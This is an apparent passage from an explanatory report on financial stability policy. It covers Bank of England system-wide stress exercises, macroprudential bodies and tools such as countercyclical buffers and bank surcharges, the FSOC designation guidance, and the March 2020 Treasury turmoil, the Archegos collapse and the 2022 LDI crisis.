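The scenario lasted ten business days. The Bank of England (2024) gave firms daily figures for about 40 market prices and rates, together with news such as the default of a hedge fund. Yields on gilts rose by 1.15 percentage points, which meant that their prices fell sharply, and company bonds fell too. The exercise then had two rounds:

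1. Funds and insurers calculated what the shock would cost them each day and said how they would respond. Banks said which clients they would lend to and how many bonds they would buy. The Bank of England compared the answers, added them up, and scaled the totals to represent whole markets.
2. The Bank of England told firms where their plans conflicted. It also made the scenario worse to reflect what they had said they would do, with lower company bond prices and tighter lending, and asked what they would now change.

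The results show how a loss on gilts could disrupt the market for company bonds. Funds, pension schemes and insurers had to provide about £94 billion of collateral. Most could do so by pledging bonds they already owned. But this used up the LDI funds' reserves, so they asked pension schemes for £16.5 billion to rebuild them. Many pension schemes had agreed in advance which assets to sell, and they sold company bonds or withdrew from funds that held them. Some insurers and banks were selling too. Banks were willing to hold only about £4 billion of these bonds for resale, so investors could not sell about £3 billion of their bonds. Lower prices in the second round attracted a few buyers, but about £2 billion remained unsold.

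The LDI funds added to the selling by trying to stay well above a safety standard that regulators had introduced after 2022. This is an example of Persaud's fallacy of composition.

The gilt market coped, but narrowly. Investors sold about £4.7 billion of gilts to banks and hedge funds. These sales used up 70% of what banks were willing to take on at the prevailing terms, and sales of another £0.5 billion of long-dated gilts would have used up the rest.

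### Plans that didn't fit together

The Bank of England could also check one firm's plan against another's. More than half of the fund managers were counting on extra repo (short-term loans against securities) to meet at least some urgent needs. Over a third of those managers had at least one fund to which no participating bank would have lent more. The banks had the money but were worried about which clients might default. A fund manager could not have discovered this by testing its own portfolio, because it depended on the banks' decisions.

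Estimates of initial margin, the collateral that a central counterparty takes against possible future losses, were even further apart. The typical clearing member, a firm that deals directly with a central counterparty, expected to pay nine times as much as the central counterparty planned to ask for. Members had assumed that margin would jump as it had in earlier crises. But the central counterparties' models already included those crises, so the new shock raised margin only slightly. Overestimating margin is the safer mistake, but the same method could produce an underestimate after a long calm period.

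The evidence is what firms said they would do, and managers may behave differently when real money is at stake. The Bank of England thought banks might be more cautious in a real crisis. The sample also favoured large firms, which banks would prioritise. The mismatch over repo is still persuasive, because the banks had little to gain by saying they would refuse their own clients.

The figures go out of date quickly. Firms answered using their positions on 31 October 2023, when hedge funds were lending more in the gilt repo market than they borrowed. A year later they were borrowing about £50 billion more than they lent. The Bank of England estimated that if the shock had come then and banks had cut repo lending to hedge funds by 10%, the funds might have sold up to £5 billion of gilts, more than doubling the total sales in the exercise. Its November *Financial Stability Report* (2026) says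 that this borrowing has fallen somewhat since July but that hedge funds' leverage is still high by past standards.

### The round on private markets

In December 2025 the Bank of England launched a second exercise, on private equity (funds that buy whole companies, often with borrowed money) and private credit (loans to companies from funds instead of banks). Together the two markets grew from about $3 trillion to $11 trillion worldwide in ten years. Companies owned by private equity account for up to 15% of British corporate debt and 10% of private sector jobs. The *Letter from the Governor to Baroness Noakes* points out that private markets have not been through a severe downturn at their current size.

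Forty-six firms agreed to take part in the Bank of England's stress test of private markets, according to The Business Times' *BOE unveils doomsday scenario for private markets stress test* (2026). They received the scenario in June 2026. Miami Herald's *Bank of England tests resilience of private markets to severe global shock* (2026) reported that the scenario describes a global recession over five years, in which the British economy shrinks by 4% and shares fall by 35%.

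The danger here develops more slowly than in the first exercise. Private loans rarely trade, and investors in these funds usually can't withdraw at short notice, so a fire sale is less likely. But companies have to replace their loans when they fall due, and if banks, funds and insurers all lend less in the same year, sound companies may be unable to find a lender. According to tradingcenter.it's *Bank of England studia il contagio del credito privato*, many loans in the scenario fall due in the third year, while funds are still finding it hard to raise money. The participating firms will again learn how others responded before they revise their own answers. The Bank of England plans to publish its final report in early 2027.

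### Banks that prepare for the test

Critics object that banks learn to pass the test instead of becoming safer, and become more alike as a result. Suppose business loans and property loans would both lose 6% in a real recession, but the supervisor's model projects a loss of only 3% on property. A bank that moves 100 from business loans to property cuts its projected loss by 3 without becoming safer. If every bank does the same, the model's error creates a new shared exposure to property prices.

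In 2013 Bernanke gave the danger of a "model monoculture", where many decision-makers rely on the same model or on models that make the same mistakes, as a reason for not publishing the Federal Reserve's models in full. In October 2025, however, the Federal Reserve asked for public comment on its models and on how it designs scenarios. The case for openness is also serious, because a bank can't properly contest a requirement based on a secret formula, and outside experts can't correct the formula's errors.

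Supervisors also reply that the scenario changes every year. In the American scenario for 2025, commercial property prices fell 30% and economic output fell 7.8%; in the 2026 scenario, they fell 39% and 4.6%. But the models used to project losses stayed largely the same, so a bank could still learn which assets do well under them. Paul Glasserman and Gowtham Tangirala of Columbia University found that banks' projected losses in one early American test closely predicted those in the next. So banks could have anticipated the results, though the finding doesn't show that they changed their portfolios to suit them.

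Capital that a bank raised to survive a fall in house prices will also absorb losses from fraud or a war. Stress tests that force banks to hold more capital can therefore help even when the scenario is wrong, although they help less if the banks have all moved into the same asset and its price then collapses.

Firms can also become more alike even when supervisors don't cause it. The Bank of England found that many participants in its first exercise measured risk in similar ways and relied on recent data, so their limits could loosen and tighten together, as limits based on value at risk do. Its exercises have no pass mark, so firms have less reason to shape their portfolios around them. But firms could still react to the findings in the same way. If every fund manager who can't count on repo decides to withdraw cash from money market funds instead, the pressure will move to those funds.

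Supervisors can also ask each bank to look for its own weak points. In a reverse stress test, the supervisor specifies the damage, and the bank works out what could cause it. For its 2026 test, the European Central Bank asked 110 banks to describe geopolitical events that would cut their CET1 ratios by at least 3 percentage points. Such a test has no single published scenario for banks to prepare for, and some banks may identify a danger that supervisors had not considered. But supervisors can't add up losses from 110 different scenarios.

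## Who can act on a system-wide warning

A stress test or a database of swaps can show that many firms are exposed to the same loss, but someone then has to make them reduce it. The de Larosière Group complained that no mechanism turned warnings into action before 2008. Governments have since created bodies to watch the whole system, but their legal powers differ greatly.

### Four bodies

| Body | Strongest power | If the recipient refuses |
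|---|---|---|
| Financial Stability Oversight Council (United States) | Puts a financial company that isn't a bank under the Federal Reserve's supervision | The company must comply, but can sue |
| European Systemic Risk Board (EU) | Issues warnings, and recommendations to "act or explain" | The board can tell EU governments and publish its criticism |
| Financial Policy Committee (Britain) | Gives binding directions to the two main financial regulators | The regulators must comply |
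| Financial Stability Board (international) | Coordinates standards and reviews how members apply them | Members face criticism from the others |

The American council brings together the heads of the main regulators under the Treasury secretary. Its strongest power, designation, moves the regulatory perimeter, the boundary around the firms and activities a supervisor may oversee. Each designation covers one company and needs the votes of two-thirds of the members, including the Treasury secretary. The council can also recommend stricter rules to a regulator, which may decline. In 2012 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) couldn't agree on new rules for money market funds, so the council proposed recommendations of its own. The council's pressure may have helped, but the SEC didn't adopt a reform until 2014, six years after the run on Reserve Primary.

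The European Systemic Risk Board can issue warnings but can't order anyone to act on them. National central bank governors hold most of the votes, so they may have to criticise one another's countries. In September 2019 the board warned several countries, including Germany, about risks in their housing markets. German authorities announced higher capital requirements for mortgages in January 2022, and the warning may have influenced that decision. House prices started falling later that year, so banks had little time to build up the extra capital first.

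Britain's committee is part of the Bank of England. It can issue directions only on tools that Parliament has approved, such as limits on banks' leverage and on mortgage lending. On other matters it makes recommendations, and the regulators must comply or explain why not. In June 2014 it recommended that lenders make no more than 15% of their new mortgages at 4.5 or more times the borrower's income. The regulators' heads sit on the committee, which helps explain why they put this into effect without a direction.

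The international board works by consensus and is not based on a treaty. Its members use their own laws to carry out what they agree. The board used to identify globally important insurers itself, but stopped in 2022. According to EconoTimes' *Seven Japanese Insurers Added to FSB Roster, Bringing Total to 24* (2026), the board's current list covers insurers that national supervisors have reported as required to plan for an orderly failure. The list therefore leaves out any insurer that its own supervisor doesn't report.

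### The countercyclical buffer

The countercyclical buffer is extra capital that banks build up during a credit boom and can use in a slump. The Basel Committee's 2010 guidance to national authorities starts from the ratio of credit to GDP, meaning everything households and businesses owe divided by a year's national output. The gap is the difference between this ratio and its long-term trend. The guide sets no buffer for a gap of up to 2 percentage points, and a buffer of 2.5% of risk-weighted assets for a gap of 10 points or more. In between, it rises in a straight line:

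**buffer = 2.5% × (gap − 2) / 8**

Suppose credit is 126% of GDP and the trend is 120%. The gap is 6 points, so the buffer is 2.5% × 4 / 8 = 1.25%. The invented bank in the previous section, with risk-weighted assets of 600, would need another 7.5 of capital. Banks normally get up to a year to meet an increase, while a cut takes effect at once. A bank that lends in several countries applies each country's rate to its loans there, so it can't avoid a country's buffer by having its headquarters elsewhere.

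The credit-to-GDP gap is a guide that national authorities can depart from. *Anchoring countercyclical capital buffers* (Drehmann, Borio and Tsatsaronis, 2011) found that it gave the best advance signal of banking crises among the indicators compared. But *The unreliability of credit-to-GDP ratio gaps in real time* (Edge and Meisenzahl, 2011) found that later revisions to the American gap were as large as the gap itself. The main difficulty is the trend against which the gap is measured. It rises during a long boom, which makes the boom look more normal, and stays high after a crash, so the gap can be negative for years even when credit is growing quickly again.

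Britain's committee therefore relies on a wider range of evidence. It announced a buffer of 0.5% in March 2016, but withdrew it that July, after the vote to leave the EU, before the buffer had taken effect. The buffer had reached 1% by March 2020, when the committee cut it to zero as the pandemic spread. The committee had already decided that the buffer should be 2% in ordinary times, and banks have had to meet that rate since July 2023. A buffer held in ordinary times is useful when a shock comes from a virus or a war, without a credit boom beforehand. It also lets officials require some capital without first proving that a boom is dangerous.

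### The surcharge on globally important banks

The surcharge depends on the bank's Basel score, described earlier, and doesn't change with the credit cycle. A score of 130 brings a surcharge of 1% of risk-weighted assets, and every full 100 points above that adds half a percentage point, up to 2.5%. Banks that score 530 or more would face 3.5%. The invented bank with a score of 380 would have a surcharge of 2%.

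The economic argument for a capital surcharge is that a bank's owners can lose only what they have invested, while its failure may cost other people far more. The Federal Reserve's *Calibrating the GSIB Surcharge* (2015) explains one way to set the surcharge, which is to make the expected harm from a giant bank's failure equal to that from an ordinary large bank's. In an invented example, the ordinary bank has a 0.4% chance of failing in a year and its failure would cost the economy 100, so the expected harm is 0.4. The giant's failure would cost 400, so its chance of failing must be 0.1% for the expected harm to be the same. If each extra percentage point of capital halves the chance of failure, the giant needs 2 points more than the ordinary bank.

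The surcharge requires a bank's owners to fund more of its business themselves, not to pay a fee. Owners usually regard this as more expensive than borrowing, and they can lower the surcharge by making the bank smaller or simpler. *GSIB surcharges and bank lending* (Favara, Ivanov and Rezende, 2021) found that American banks subject to the surcharge lent less to companies, but the companies borrowed from other banks instead, so their total borrowing didn't fall. This suggests that the surcharge costs the economy little. It also moves lending towards banks whose failure would do less damage, which is roughly what its designers wanted.

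### Evidence that the tools work

The best evidence on buffers comes from the Spanish rules mentioned earlier, which from 2000 made banks build up provisions in good years. *Macroprudential Policy, Countercyclical Bank Capital Buffers, and Credit Supply* (Jiménez, Ongena and colleagues, 2017) uses records of individual loans to compare how banks with larger and smaller buffers treated the same company. Looking at the same company separates the effect of the buffer from differences in customers, since banks with small buffers might also have weaker customers.

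When the crisis came, Spanish companies whose banks had buffers 1 percentage point larger received about 9 percentage points more credit. Their employment was about 6 points higher, and they were about 1 point more likely to survive. The buffers did less to restrain the property boom. Banks that had to make larger provisions cut their lending, but their customers found other lenders and the boom continued. The provisions were far too small for the losses, and in 2012 the government needed a European loan to rescue the country's banks.

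Authorities can also restrict borrowers, by limiting a mortgage relative to the home's value or the repayments relative to the borrower's income. Kuttner and Shim (2016) examined 57 economies in *Can non-interest rate policies stabilize housing markets?* and found that a typical tightening of the limit on repayments slowed housing credit growth by roughly 4 to 7 percentage points over the following year. The effect on house prices was much less clear.

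Araujo, Patnam and colleagues (2020) combined 58 studies in *Effects of Macroprudential Policy* and also found that tightening reduced credit on average, with weaker and less certain effects on house prices. Tightening also caused some loss of economic activity in the short run. Authorities tighten when credit is already growing fast, which can make a useful measure look ineffective in studies of this kind. Most of these studies measure credit growth because there have been too few crises since 2008 to test whether the tools prevent them.

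Lending also shifts to firms that the rules don't cover. In *Does Macro-Prudential Regulation Leak?* (2014), Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek used the different capital requirements that British supervisors had long set for each bank. Banks lent less when their requirement rose, but branches of foreign banks, which those requirements didn't cover, lent more and replaced about a third of the lost credit. A measure that cut lending by £30 million at the regulated banks would thus reduce total lending by only about £20 million.

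Risk may return to banks indirectly when regulators try to limit it. In 2013 American regulators discouraged banks from making new loans to heavily indebted companies. Kim, Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Macroprudential policy and the revolving door of risk*, found that large banks cut this lending and other lenders took it over. Those lenders also borrowed more from banks, possibly to fund the loans. A supervisor who looked only at the banks' own lending to indebted companies would have concluded that the policy had worked.

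### Why officials hesitate

Even an official who trusts these tools has reasons to wait. Suppose that a crisis would cost 100 and has a 4% chance of happening each year, and that a measure costing 1 a year would cut the chance to 2%. The expected benefit is 2 a year, twice the cost. But over a five-year term, the measure raises the chance of avoiding a crisis only from 81.5% to 90.4%, so it prevents a crisis in about 9 terms out of 100. Nobody can tell which terms those are, while in every term some people can't get a mortgage because of the measure and know whom to blame.

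If a crisis comes after an official has tightened policy, the policy will look like a failure, whereas an official who did nothing can say, as Bernanke did, that nobody could have foreseen the crisis. Banks and borrowers who bear the cost of a measure will lobby against it, while the people it would protect don't know that they would benefit.

The design of the institution makes some difference. *Financial Stability Committees and Basel III Macroprudential Capital Buffers* (Edge and Liang, 2020) found that countries were more likely to use the countercyclical buffer if their financial stability committees had stronger governance and fewer member agencies, and even more likely if the committee or the finance ministry could set the buffer directly. Countries that already wanted to act may have created stronger committees, so the design may not be the whole cause. The United States has a large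 committee that cannot set the buffer. The Federal Reserve sets it, and kept it at zero throughout the long expansion before the pandemic.

Officials can also have good reason to hesitate, since a gap that statisticians may later revise away is a weak basis for refusing people credit. But if they wait for conclusive evidence, the banks may no longer be able to raise capital.

### Designation from AIG to MetLife

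Designation was meant to prevent another AIG, a company that could damage the whole system but that no supervisor properly oversaw as a whole. The council designated AIG and GE Capital, the lending arm of General Electric, in July 2013, the insurer Prudential Financial that September, and the insurer MetLife in December 2014. GE sold most of GE Capital's business, and the council lifted GE Capital's designation in June 2016. GE also had commercial reasons to sell, but it had openly sought release from designation, so the threat of stricter supervision probably had some of the effect intended for the surcharge.

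MetLife sued to overturn its designation. The council had argued that if MetLife got into serious trouble, it might have to sell assets quickly, and that its lenders and trading partners would lose money. On 30 March 2016 a federal district court in Washington cancelled the designation. Judge Rosemary Collyer held that the council had committed itself in its 2012 guidance to assessing how vulnerable a company was to distress, but had instead assumed the distress without explaining the change. She also found that the council had not properly estimated the resulting losses and had refused to consider what designation would cost MetLife.

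The ruling exposed a disagreement about what the law requires. Under the Dodd-Frank Act, the council may designate a company if its material financial distress "could pose a threat" to financial stability. One can read this as requiring the council to consider only the consequences of distress, as a fire inspector might consider what would happen if a chemical plant burned down. The court objected that supervision is costly and makes little sense if the company is extremely unlikely to fail or if supervision would make no difference.

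The government appealed but dropped the case in January 2018 under a new administration. The council released AIG in September 2017 and Prudential in October 2018, which left no designated companies. It has not designated another company since MetLife.

### The guidance of 2019, 2023 and 2026

In December 2019 the council adopted the court's approach in new guidance. It would first try an "activities-based approach", looking for risky practices across the market and asking existing regulators to deal with them. It would consider designating a company only if that failed, and only after estimating the company's likelihood of distress and weighing the costs and benefits of designation. regreport.info's *Guidance ‘transforms’ non-bank designation process with cost-benefit analysis, more* (2019) reported that the council also cut the process from three stages to two and gave companies ways to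 resolve its concerns before or after designation.

The council reversed most of this in November 2023. It no longer had to start with activities, estimate the likelihood of distress or compare costs and benefits. Janet Yellen, then Treasury secretary, had said that designation under the 2019 procedure could take six years. But the council designated no companies under the easier rules, so the procedure can't have been the only obstacle.

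On 25 March 2026 the council voted unanimously to propose a return to the 2019 approach, according to The MortgagePoint's *Treasury Council Issues Proposed Guidance on Nonbank Financial Company Designations* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said it should focus first on activities and practices across markets instead of singling out companies. The full proposal, in the Federal Register (2026), contains several changes:

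- A "threat" to stability would have to be capable of inflicting "severe damage" on the economy. The 2023 standard was an event that could "substantially impair" the financial system's ability to support economic activity.
- The council would designate a company only if the expected benefits justified the costs, including costs to economic growth.
- Before designation, the council would name steps that the company or its regulators could take, and would generally expect them to remove the risk within 180 days.
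- The council could send a regulator a written notice of a risk and ask for a written reply on what it planned to do. This resembles the European "act or explain" procedure.
- The council would also consider whether burdensome regulation was itself a risk to stability because it held back growth.

Starting with activities makes macroprudential sense. If fifty hedge funds buy the same bonds with borrowed money, none may be large enough to designate, but together they can cause a fire sale. Designating one of them would also push the business to the other forty-nine. But the approach depends on a regulator that has the power to act and is willing to use it. AIG's parent company had a supervisor before 2008, and the American regulators who could have restrained mortgage lending didn't.

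The likelihood test has a different weakness, which is that the council could use market prices to judge how close a company was to default. Before the last crisis, such prices implied that the risk in large banks was at a historic low. The proposal partly allows for this by having the council assume a period of general stress and consider dangers without a precedent, and by not requiring it to show that distress was reasonably likely.

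The cost-benefit test would probably also favour inaction. A company can give the council a figure for the cost of new staff, reports and capital. The benefit is a small reduction in the chance of a rare disaster, and the council admits in the Federal Register that such benefits are hard to quantify. It would still consider benefits it could not quantify, but the company could challenge its judgement in court. The council also concedes that the new steps may delay its response to a threat that designation would handle better, though it would keep an emergency power to act faster.

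A council that ignored costs might lose in court again. Sullivan & Cromwell (2026), a law firm, links the cost-benefit test directly to the MetLife ruling. But the higher threshold for what counts as a threat and the 180-day period go further than the ruling required. Companies that might be designated welcomed the proposal. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Shift on Nonbank Risks Hailed by Asset Managers, Insurers* (2026) reported that it would make it "all but impossible" for the Federal Reserve to supervise them, and a commentator in American Banker's *FSOC guidance sets 'very high' bar for nonbank designation* also thought the bar for designation was very high.

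The proposal was not yet final by the autumn. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *READOUT* (2026) of the council's 15 July meeting records that members heard a summary of the public comments and would continue to work on the guidance. Newsroom America's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026) reports that when they met again on 29 September, they voted on the budget and the July minutes. The 2023 guidance still applies until the council replaces it.

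## Shocks that began outside the banks

Borrowing by companies outside banking made three shocks worse while American officials were rewriting the procedure for supervising such companies. In March 2020 investors struggled to sell US government bonds. In March 2021 the investment firm Archegos collapsed and cost its banks about $10 billion. In September 2022 British pension funds had to sell government bonds into a falling market. Central banks ended the 2020 and 2022 shocks by buying bonds.

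### March 2020

One trade drew particular attention afterwards. It uses Treasury futures, which are contracts to deliver a US government bond on a set date at a price agreed today. If demand for futures is strong enough, their price rises above what it costs to buy the bond and hold it until that date. A hedge fund can then buy the bond, sell the future and keep the difference. This is the basis trade, and Barth and Kahn (2020), in *Basis Trades and Treasury Market Illiquidity*, give a formula for the profit that amounts to:

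**profit = futures price − bond price − interest on the loan that pays for the bond**

Suppose the bond costs 100, the future for delivery in three months sells at 100.50, and the interest comes to 0.40. The fund then makes 0.10. A repo lender typically lends about 98 against a Treasury bond worth 100, so the fund puts in only 2 of its own money (ignoring the deposit on the future) and earns 5% in three months. The two prices must be equal on the delivery date, so a fund that can hold both positions until then is almost certain to make its profit. But if the futures price first rises by 1 and the bond's price doesn't, the fund must immediately pay 1 in cash, half of what it put in. It may also have to renew its loan every day.

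By February 2020 many funds had made this trade. *Sizing hedge funds' Treasury market activities and holdings* (Banegas, Monin and Petrasek, 2021) estimated that large hedge funds held $1.1 trillion of Treasury bonds, and that their total Treasury positions, including derivatives, had doubled in two years. Fifty funds accounted for 85% of those positions. The growth may partly have been a side effect of making banks safer. Asset managers wanted more futures, but capital costs and new leverage rules may have discouraged banks from supplying them, so hedge funds supplied them instead.

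At first investors reacted to the pandemic as they usually do in a panic, by selling risky assets and buying government bonds. By mid-March, according to the Financial Stability Board's *Holistic Review of the March Market Turmoil* (2020), they were selling even government bonds to raise cash. The yield on ten-year Treasury bonds rose by 0.64 percentage points between 9 and 18 March, meaning their price fell when it would normally have risen. Futures held their value better than the bonds, so the basis trade lost money and funds faced demands for cash.

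The hedge funds probably added to a problem that others had started, but how much they contributed is disputed. Banegas and colleagues estimated that they sold $173 billion of Treasury bonds in March, mostly to get out of basis trades, while the Financial Stability Board put the unwinding of these trades at almost $90 billion. Foreign holders sold more, almost $300 billion that month, and mutual funds sold $266 billion over the quarter, a fifth of what they had owned. Barth and Kahn noted that the bonds used in basis trades became more valuable in March, which is hard to explain if hedge funds' forced selling was driving the market down.

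The hedge funds' lenders don't seem to have forced them to sell. Kruttli, Monin and colleagues (2021), in *Hedge Fund Treasury Trading and Funding Fragility*, found that the average fund trading Treasury bonds lost 7% and cut its positions by close to 20%, although the volume and terms of its repo borrowing hardly changed. In a later version of the paper, *LTCM Redux* (2024), they used the funds' reported value at risk and pointed to the funds' internal risk limits. If that is right, the funds sold because measured risk jumped, which, as described earlier, forces all firms with similar limits to shrink.

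Investors withdrew $125 billion, or 11% of assets, from American money market funds that lend to companies and banks. Those open to large institutions lost about 30%. A fund could charge investors for withdrawing, or stop withdrawals, if its easily sold assets fell below 30% of its total assets. The rule was meant to protect investors who stayed, but the Financial Stability Board thought it may have encouraged people to leave before their fund reached the threshold.

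Banks were much stronger than in 2008 and didn't become a source of panic, but their trading desks could not or would not buy everything that investors wanted to sell. The Federal Reserve bought $1 trillion of Treasury bonds in the first quarter of 2020, and *The Treasury Market in Spring 2020* (Vissing-Jorgensen, 2021) concludes from the timing that these purchases brought yields down. The central banks of the large advanced economies expanded their assets by $7 trillion in eight months, compared with about $3 trillion in the year after Lehman Brothers failed.

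Supervisors had partial data beforehand. Large hedge funds filed Form PF, but it combined a fund's Treasury bonds and Treasury derivatives in one figure and didn't show which securities backed its repo loans. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission had data on futures. The Office of Financial Research had started collecting data on centrally cleared repo in October 2019, but had none on the large share of repo that hedge funds arranged privately with their lenders. Banegas and colleagues had to infer the size of the basis trade by comparing these sources, and published their estimate 19 months after the event. Even then, estimates depended on the method used. Theirs showed hedge funds' Treasury holdings falling by $75 billion in the first quarter, while another official estimate showed a fall of only $19 billion.

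The Office of Financial Research has since begun collecting the missing repo data. The Financial Stability Board started a work programme on money market funds, margin calls, bond markets and investment funds that promise quick withdrawals. It acknowledged that the central banks' purchases had not fixed the underlying weaknesses, and that investors might take more risk if they expected another rescue.

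### Archegos

Archegos was the family office of Bill Hwang, a former hedge fund manager. Most of what is publicly known about its dealings with banks comes from Credit Suisse's *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021), which a law firm prepared for the bank's board after more than 80 interviews.

Archegos made most of its bets through equity swaps. If a share rose, the bank paid Archegos the gain, and if it fell, Archegos paid the bank. This had much the same effect as borrowing from the bank to buy the share, but Archegos didn't have to disclose its stake as a large shareholder would. To protect itself, the bank took a deposit called initial margin. In 2019 Archegos pointed out that another bank required less margin, and Credit Suisse cut its standard rate from an average of 20% of the position to 7.5%.

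Credit Suisse also fixed the deposit in dollars when each swap began. Suppose Archegos takes a position worth 100 and deposits 7.5. If the shares double, the position is worth 200 but the deposit is still 7.5, so it covers a fall of less than 4%. The bank has to pay Archegos the gain of 100, which Archegos can use as a deposit on more swaps. In just over a week in March 2021, Credit Suisse paid out $2.4 billion of gains that Archegos had left with it.

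On 22 March the media company ViacomCBS, Archegos's largest holding, announced that it would sell new shares. Its share price fell 6.7% that day and kept falling. On 24 March another large holding, Tencent Music, lost about 20%. Credit Suisse demanded over $2.8 billion on 25 March, but Archegos had run out of cash. That evening Archegos told its banks it had positions of $120 billion and only $9 billion to $10 billion of its own money left.

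Archegos asked the banks to wait while it sold its shares gradually, and they refused. They would probably have lost less if they had all agreed, but each did better by selling before the others. The banks then discussed sending their positions to an independent third party, who would add them up and limit how fast each bank could sell the shares they had in common. No bank could tell the others what it held, and their lawyers read out a script on every call to remind them. Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Deutsche Bank declined to take part in a coordinated sale, and only Credit Suisse, UBS and Nomura eventually agreed to one.

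| Bank | Loss |
|---|---|
| Credit Suisse | $5.5 billion |
| Nomura | About $2.9 billion |
| Morgan Stanley | About $1 billion |
| UBS | About $774 million |
| Goldman Sachs, Deutsche Bank, Wells Fargo | Immaterial, according to the banks |

Credit Suisse's staff knew about the danger, even though they couldn't see the other banks' positions. In February 2021 an analyst warned his manager that if one of Archegos's big holdings got into trouble, "all brokers would be looking to exit simultaneously". The warning went no further up the business, and the committee that discussed Archegos in March didn't hear it. Nobody at the bank knew how large the other banks' positions were, or pressed Archegos hard enough to find out. Credit Suisse's own positions were about $20 billion in early March, roughly a sixth of the total that Archegos later gave.

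Archegos had also told the bank in February that it had $6.6 billion in spare cash and margin. That was reassuring, but all of Archegos's other banks had claims on the same money, and their demands used it up first. The buyers of AIG's credit default swaps had made the same mistake of relying on money that others could also claim.

Credit Suisse should have acted on its own figures. By August 2020 one measure of its possible loss on Archegos had reached almost $530 million, against a limit of $20 million. Archegos was also over its limit in the bank's stress test, which assumed a severe fall in share prices. The business side persuaded the risk managers to use a milder scenario called "Bad Week", but Archegos was still over the limit. Both scenarios were also flawed because they applied the same fall across the market. Archegos had bet against broad share indices, so in a general fall its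 gains on those bets would have offset some of its losses. Neither test measured what would happen if its few large holdings fell and the rest of the market didn't.

When risk staff proposed asking for another $1 billion of margin, the business side objected that this was "pretty much asking them to move their business". Competition between banks therefore mattered as well as secrecy, because a bank that demanded enough margin could lose the client to one that didn't. A common minimum would have removed that problem, but no single bank could set one.

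Regulators may have had some of the evidence too. The Risk.net article *Only regulators can clear up Credit Suisse’s Archegos mess* pointed out that American rules require swap dealers to file quarterly reports on their risks, and that the law firm's report does not mention these filings.

Credit Suisse afterwards capped how much it would finance for any one client, introduced minimum margins and dismissed several employees. These measures protect a bank from its own client, but the bank still doesn't know what that client owes elsewhere. Although family offices generally don't file Form PF, a supervisor could work out most of what a client owes by asking each bank for its swaps with that client, as long as the banks used the same identifier for the client and one authority could see all the answers.

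### British pension funds in 2022

A pension scheme that has promised payments decades from now needs more money today if interest rates fall. Many British schemes protected themselves with the LDI funds described earlier, which buy gilts partly with borrowed money. The gilts gain value when rates fall, which makes up for the scheme's larger obligations, and lose value when rates rise and those obligations shrink.

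The two effects may balance over thirty years, but the fund's lenders want their collateral now. In this invented example, a fund has 25 of its own money and borrows 75, and its lenders will lend no more than 80% of the value of its gilts. When yields rise by half a percentage point, long-dated gilts lose about 10%:

| | Gilts | Debt | Most the lenders allow | The fund's own money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
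| At the start | 100 | 75 | 80 | 25 |
| Prices fall 10% | 90 | 75 | 72 | 15 |
| The fund sells 15 | 75 | 60 | 60 | 15 |
| Prices fall another 5% | 71.25 | 60 | 57 | 11.25 |
| The fund sells 15 | 56.25 | 45 | 45 | 11.25 |

After the first fall the fund is only 3 over its borrowing limit, but it has to sell 15 of gilts, because every gilt it sells also reduces the collateral it can borrow against. If the pension scheme sends 3 in cash instead, the fund doesn't need to sell anything. Whether the fund has to sell therefore depends largely on how quickly the scheme can raise the cash. If many funds sell in the same week, their sales push gilt prices down again.

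On 23 September 2022 the British government announced large tax cuts without saying how it would pay for them. Long-dated gilt yields rose by 0.3 percentage points that day and by about 1.3 points in total within days, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Risks from leverage* (2022), a summary of a speech by Sarah Breeden of the Bank of England. In the example, a rise of that size would cut the gilts' value to about 74, less than the fund's debt of 75.

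The Bank of England learned of the danger largely through phone calls with fund managers. Professional Pensions' *Bank of England says lessons must be learned from LDI crisis* reports that the first concerns came up on 23 September. Four days later, several managers told the Bank that some of their funds would probably soon owe more than they owned. Pensions Expert reported that funds had used up their reserves and had to sell assets when there were few buyers. Pooled funds were the worst affected. Many pension schemes share each pooled fund, so the manager has to collect cash from all of them.

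On 28 September the Bank announced that it would buy long-dated gilts. Its deputy governor, Jon Cunliffe (2022), told Parliament that this was the first time it had stepped into the gilt market to protect financial stability. In October it extended the purchases to gilts whose payments rise with inflation. The programme lasted 13 days and came to £19.3 billion, according to Pensions Age's *Lessons 'must be learned' from liquidity issues, says BofE*. The purchases gave the funds time to raise cash from their pension schemes. Cunliffe said that without them, many funds would have become worthless to the schemes that owned them, and yields would have jumped again.

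In 2018 the Bank's Financial Policy Committee examined how investors outside banking would cope with margin calls if interest rates rose sharply, and called for closer monitoring of LDI funds. It had not tested a rise as large and as fast as the one in September 2022. A harsher test of each fund by itself would also have missed part of the problem, because the funds' combined sales pushed yields up further. A test of whether the schemes could pay their pensions would have been reassuring, since higher yields made the pensions cheaper to provide. The schemes had enough assets but lacked cash at short notice, so the industry has a good case when it rejects suggestions that they were close to insolvency.

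The committee also lacked the power to fix the problems it found. As Breeden explained in *The building blocks of resilience*, the committee has no specific responsibility for pension schemes or LDI funds. The Pensions Regulator oversees the schemes, and many of the funds were legally based in Ireland or Luxembourg. After the crisis, the committee recommended a minimum standard of resilience for the funds. In the later system-wide exercise, the funds tried to stay well above that minimum.

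### Missing data, mild scenarios and the regulatory perimeter

The three episodes support different remedies. Archegos best supports combining data that firms already hold. Each bank knew its own positions exactly, and simply adding them up would have shown that a firm with perhaps $20 billion had bets worth several times as much, many of them on the same few shares. But one bank ignored its own risk limit even when the measured risk was more than 25 times that limit, so it might have ignored the total too. A supervisor with the total would have had less reason to ignore it, because it had no fees to lose.

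Better data would have helped less in March 2020. It would have shown the size of the basis trade much sooner, and supervisors might then have asked lenders to demand more collateral from hedge funds while markets were calm. But most of the selling came from mutual funds, foreign holders and others whose holdings were already fairly well known. Nobody had good reason to expect so many of them to need cash in the same week, and more data on their holdings would not have predicted it.

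The main failing with the pension funds was that the assumed shock was too mild. The managers knew how much their funds had borrowed and could calculate how far gilt prices would fall if yields rose by 1.3 points. They had not prepared for such a rise because yields had not moved so fast before. A scenario that added the effect of forced sales to the first rise in yields would have produced a larger shock without anyone predicting a tax announcement.

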